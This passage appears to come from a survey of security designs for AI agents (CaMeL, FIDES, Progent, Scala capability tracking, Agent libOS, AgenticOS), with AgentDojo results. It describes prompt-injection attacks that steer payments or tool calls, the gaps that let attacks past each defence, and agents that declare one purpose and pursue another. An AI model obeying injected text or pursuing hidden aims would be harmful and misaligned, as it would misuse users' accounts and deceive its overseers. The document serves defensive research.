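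*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical model of this kind of tracking. In the model, changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that tests as trusted, but the guarantee depends on the policy testing the right values. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that an attacker can do some harm even when the agent follows its plan, by controlling values that the plan uses as arguments or in its decisions. If the plan is to pay an invoice immediately if it is overdue and otherwise wait, a false due date is enough to trigger the payment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering. The paper extends CaMeL to teams of agents by keeping untrusted data out of the instructions that one agent gives another, but branch steering remains possible.

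FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, also tracks where data came from but does not need a complete plan in advance. Each piece of data, and the conversation as a whole, has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a separate model with no tools answer a question about the text. If the main model reads the text directly, the whole conversation is labeled untrusted, and the policy blocks most tool calls that could do harm.

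Suppose Ana asks her agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. The agent has to learn whether the emails contain a request before it can choose its next step. In the FIDES design, the separate model may answer only yes or no, so an attacker controls one bit instead of a whole paragraph. If the answer is yes, the separate model puts the meeting's details into a second variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the main model reading it.

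Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four parts of AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Excluding those the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies, and none succeeded with policies in place. When nobody attacked it, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks without policies and 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with policies. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, used FIDES's variables better and completed more tasks overall.

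The perfect security result comes from favourable conditions. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that one of AgentDojo's attacks used, whereas a company would have to work out which fields a stranger could write. FIDES can also require a trusted recipient, but the policies in these tests did not check arguments. They stopped a hostile email from causing a new payment, but they could still have let a payment that Ana requested go to an account number that an attacker had written.

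Labels also don't show whether an action makes sense. In one test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent never read the transaction's description, which a stranger might have written. It decided the transaction was suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. FIDES allowed this because the model had seen only trusted data.

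### Rules on arguments

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks what a call contains instead of where the contents came from. It provides a small language for rules about tools and their arguments. A rule for the plumber could allow `send_money` only if the recipient is Harper Plumbing's account and the amount is at most $480. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Each rule is checked against one call at a time, so this one would permit a second payment of $480 unless somebody removed it after the first. The payer avoids this by keeping a running total.

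People could write such rules by hand, but Progent normally has a language model write them from the user's request. The model may propose different rules after a tool returns new information. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If they would, the change needs approval. Otherwise, Progent applies it automatically. For example, lowering the limit from $480 to $400 takes effect at once, but adding a second recipient needs approval.

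The solver prevents hostile text from quietly giving the agent new permissions, but it cannot check whether the existing permissions are right. If Ana asks the agent to pay a bill and the initial rules allow any recipient, a forged bill could lead the model to allow payments only to the attacker's account. The solver would accept that change because it only removes permissions.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and let the agent complete about as many tasks as before. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically accepted every expansion to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Progent also combined the model's rules with a general one that allowed harmless tools for reading information.

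*Bounded Agents* (2026) compares Progent, using handwritten rules, with another system that limits what agents can delegate. No attack succeeded against either system, and under attack they completed 59.7% and 58.8% of banking tasks. Once somebody has written good rules, the choice of system to enforce them may not matter much.

### Checking the agent's code before it runs

Odersky and colleagues have the agent write a program in Scala, a general programming language, instead of calling tools one by one. Before the program runs, Scala's compiler works out which capabilities each part could use and rejects the program if any part uses one it should not. The agent must use a safe subset of Scala, which leaves out the features that would let a program hide a capability from the compiler. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof for a mathematical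 model of this kind of capability tracking.

The method protects secrets particularly well. Suppose Ana wants a summary of a confidential contract but does not trust the company that runs the agent's model. The agent's code receives the contract in a sealed wrapper. It can transform the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities, which therefore cannot write to a file or use the network. The code can also send the wrapped contract to a second model that Ana trusts, and the summary comes back wrapped. If the code prints the summary, Ana sees the text on her screen, while the agent's model receives only asterisks.

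Odersky and colleagues tested two models with ten planted instructions in each of twelve tasks, plus eleven direct requests for secrets. With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 of 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Agents writing Scala did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better on customer service tasks than agents using ordinary tool calls. On a set of programming problems, the one model tested did slightly worse with Scala, scoring 41.7% against 43.3%.

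They also ran AgentDojo and compared their results with those CaMeL's developers had published for the same models. The table shows the share of tasks completed in each part of the benchmark.

| Model and system | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 963 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, tracked capabilities | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 of 963 |
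| o4-mini, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 of 963 |
| o4-mini, tracked capabilities | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 of 963 |

Odersky and colleagues call task completion with tracked capabilities and with CaMeL comparable. That seems generous for o4-mini, which completed 29 percentage points fewer workspace tasks and 21 points fewer Slack tasks with tracked capabilities. The one attack that succeeded against tracked capabilities was harmless. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel.

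Tracked capabilities do not stop an agent that is allowed to make payments from paying the wrong person. Odersky and colleagues argue that a harmful injection must either leak private data or trigger a capability that the agent was not given. A payment to an attacker need not do either, because the agent may hold the payment capability for a legitimate bill. The compiler can confirm that the agent's code may call `send_money`, but not that the recipient is the right one. The library through which the agent's code reaches the outside world could check the recipient, but Odersky and colleagues leave such checks to future work.

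### Two operating-system designs for agents

Two designs from June 2026 would build these decisions into the system that runs the agent. Only one has been implemented, as a working prototype.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) addresses the problem that agents can now acquire new tools while they work, for example by writing one or loading a package of instructions. It separates having a tool from having permission to use it on something. An agent that writes itself an email tool still cannot send email unless it holds a capability for that. The person who sets up a task can also set a limit for that task that no capability may exceed. A helper agent can receive only permissions that its parent has.

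If an agent tries to send sensitive data to a recipient that the system does not fully trust, Agent libOS can ask a person to approve a single release. The approval covers one version of the data and one recipient, and it expires after one use. If Ana approves a summary for her accountant, the agent cannot use that approval to send a different summary, or to send the same one to anybody else. Her approval also cannot substitute for a capability the agent lacks, so a tired user who agrees to everything can do less harm.

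In Zhang's tests, the prototype completed all 33 scripted tasks, and none of its 119 actions was unauthorised. A simpler program that only asked for confirmation before tool calls performed 64 actions on the same tasks, 20 of them unauthorised. The scripts followed prepared plans, so the results show that the checks worked in these cases, but not how a model would behave under attack. In a separate test, one real model completed 12 longer jobs safely, which is too few to estimate how often it would fail. Zhang did not measure speed, and does not claim that the system isolates programs as strongly as a kernel does. It runs as ordinary software and relies on the operating system beneath it.

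*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much larger change but reports no implementation or measurements. An agent would submit a manifest before it starts, listing the documents it may read, the websites it may contact, where it may send output and which actions need a person's confirmation. A tool would then build the agent's private set of functions. An agent whose manifest does not mention the network would have no function for using it. The design also leaves out general operations such as opening any file or starting any program, so most existing software would not run inside it.

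AgenticOS does not really settle who should decide what an agent is granted. The agent submits the manifest, yet the security argument depends on manifests coming from a trusted source. On Fuchsia, by comparison, a component's manifest is only a request, and its parent decides what to supply. Zhao and colleagues discuss agents that declare one purpose and pursue another, such as an agent that claims to analyse data but scans the network. They acknowledge that no analysis can always detect this in advance, and propose restricted programming languages, monitoring while the agent runs and mandatory confirmation for actions such as transferring funds.

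### When nobody knows the task in advance

All these methods work best when the user's request makes clear what the agent will need. Shi and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must summarise the user's recent messages and post the summary on Slack.

The user could start by granting the agent access to everything it might need, including the mailbox, Slack and the calendar. The agent would never have to stop and ask, but one hostile message among the recent emails could lead it to misuse any of those grants. Revoking the grants when the job is done would protect later jobs but not this one.

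The agent could instead request capabilities as it finds it needs them. In the example, Progent's model reads the to-do list and proposes three more tools, and the solver flags the change for the user's approval. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the rule to messages for that name, without asking anybody. If a hostile email then leads the model to propose a tool for sending email, the user gets a second request and can refuse it.

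Only 6% of Progent's proposed changes on AgentDojo needed approval. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many questions a busy user would face in a day, or how well people would answer them. The legitimate and hostile requests both come from text in an email, so the user has to tell them apart. A powerbox-style dialog might help by showing Ana a list of colleagues and letting her pick who should receive the summary, instead of asking whether the agent may use Slack.

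Another model could also make the decision. If it sees only Ana's request, a stranger's email cannot influence it. Progent's first set of rules comes from such a model, and those rules alone cut successful attacks to 2.5%. But that model cannot know what is on the to-do list. If it reads the list to update the rules, an attacker can try to fool it as well. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because the update depends on the model recognising hostile instructions. To reduce the risk, Progent first decides, without looking at the new text, whether an update is necessary. It also relies on the solver to catch expansions, which helps only if somebody then reviews them.

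Costa and colleagues describe a compromise they did not test. The agent's main model, which has not read the untrusted text, lists a few possible actions, and a separate model that does read the text can only choose from that list. If the list contains scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding a message to one named colleague, a hostile email can make the second model choose the wrong action but cannot add a payment to the list.
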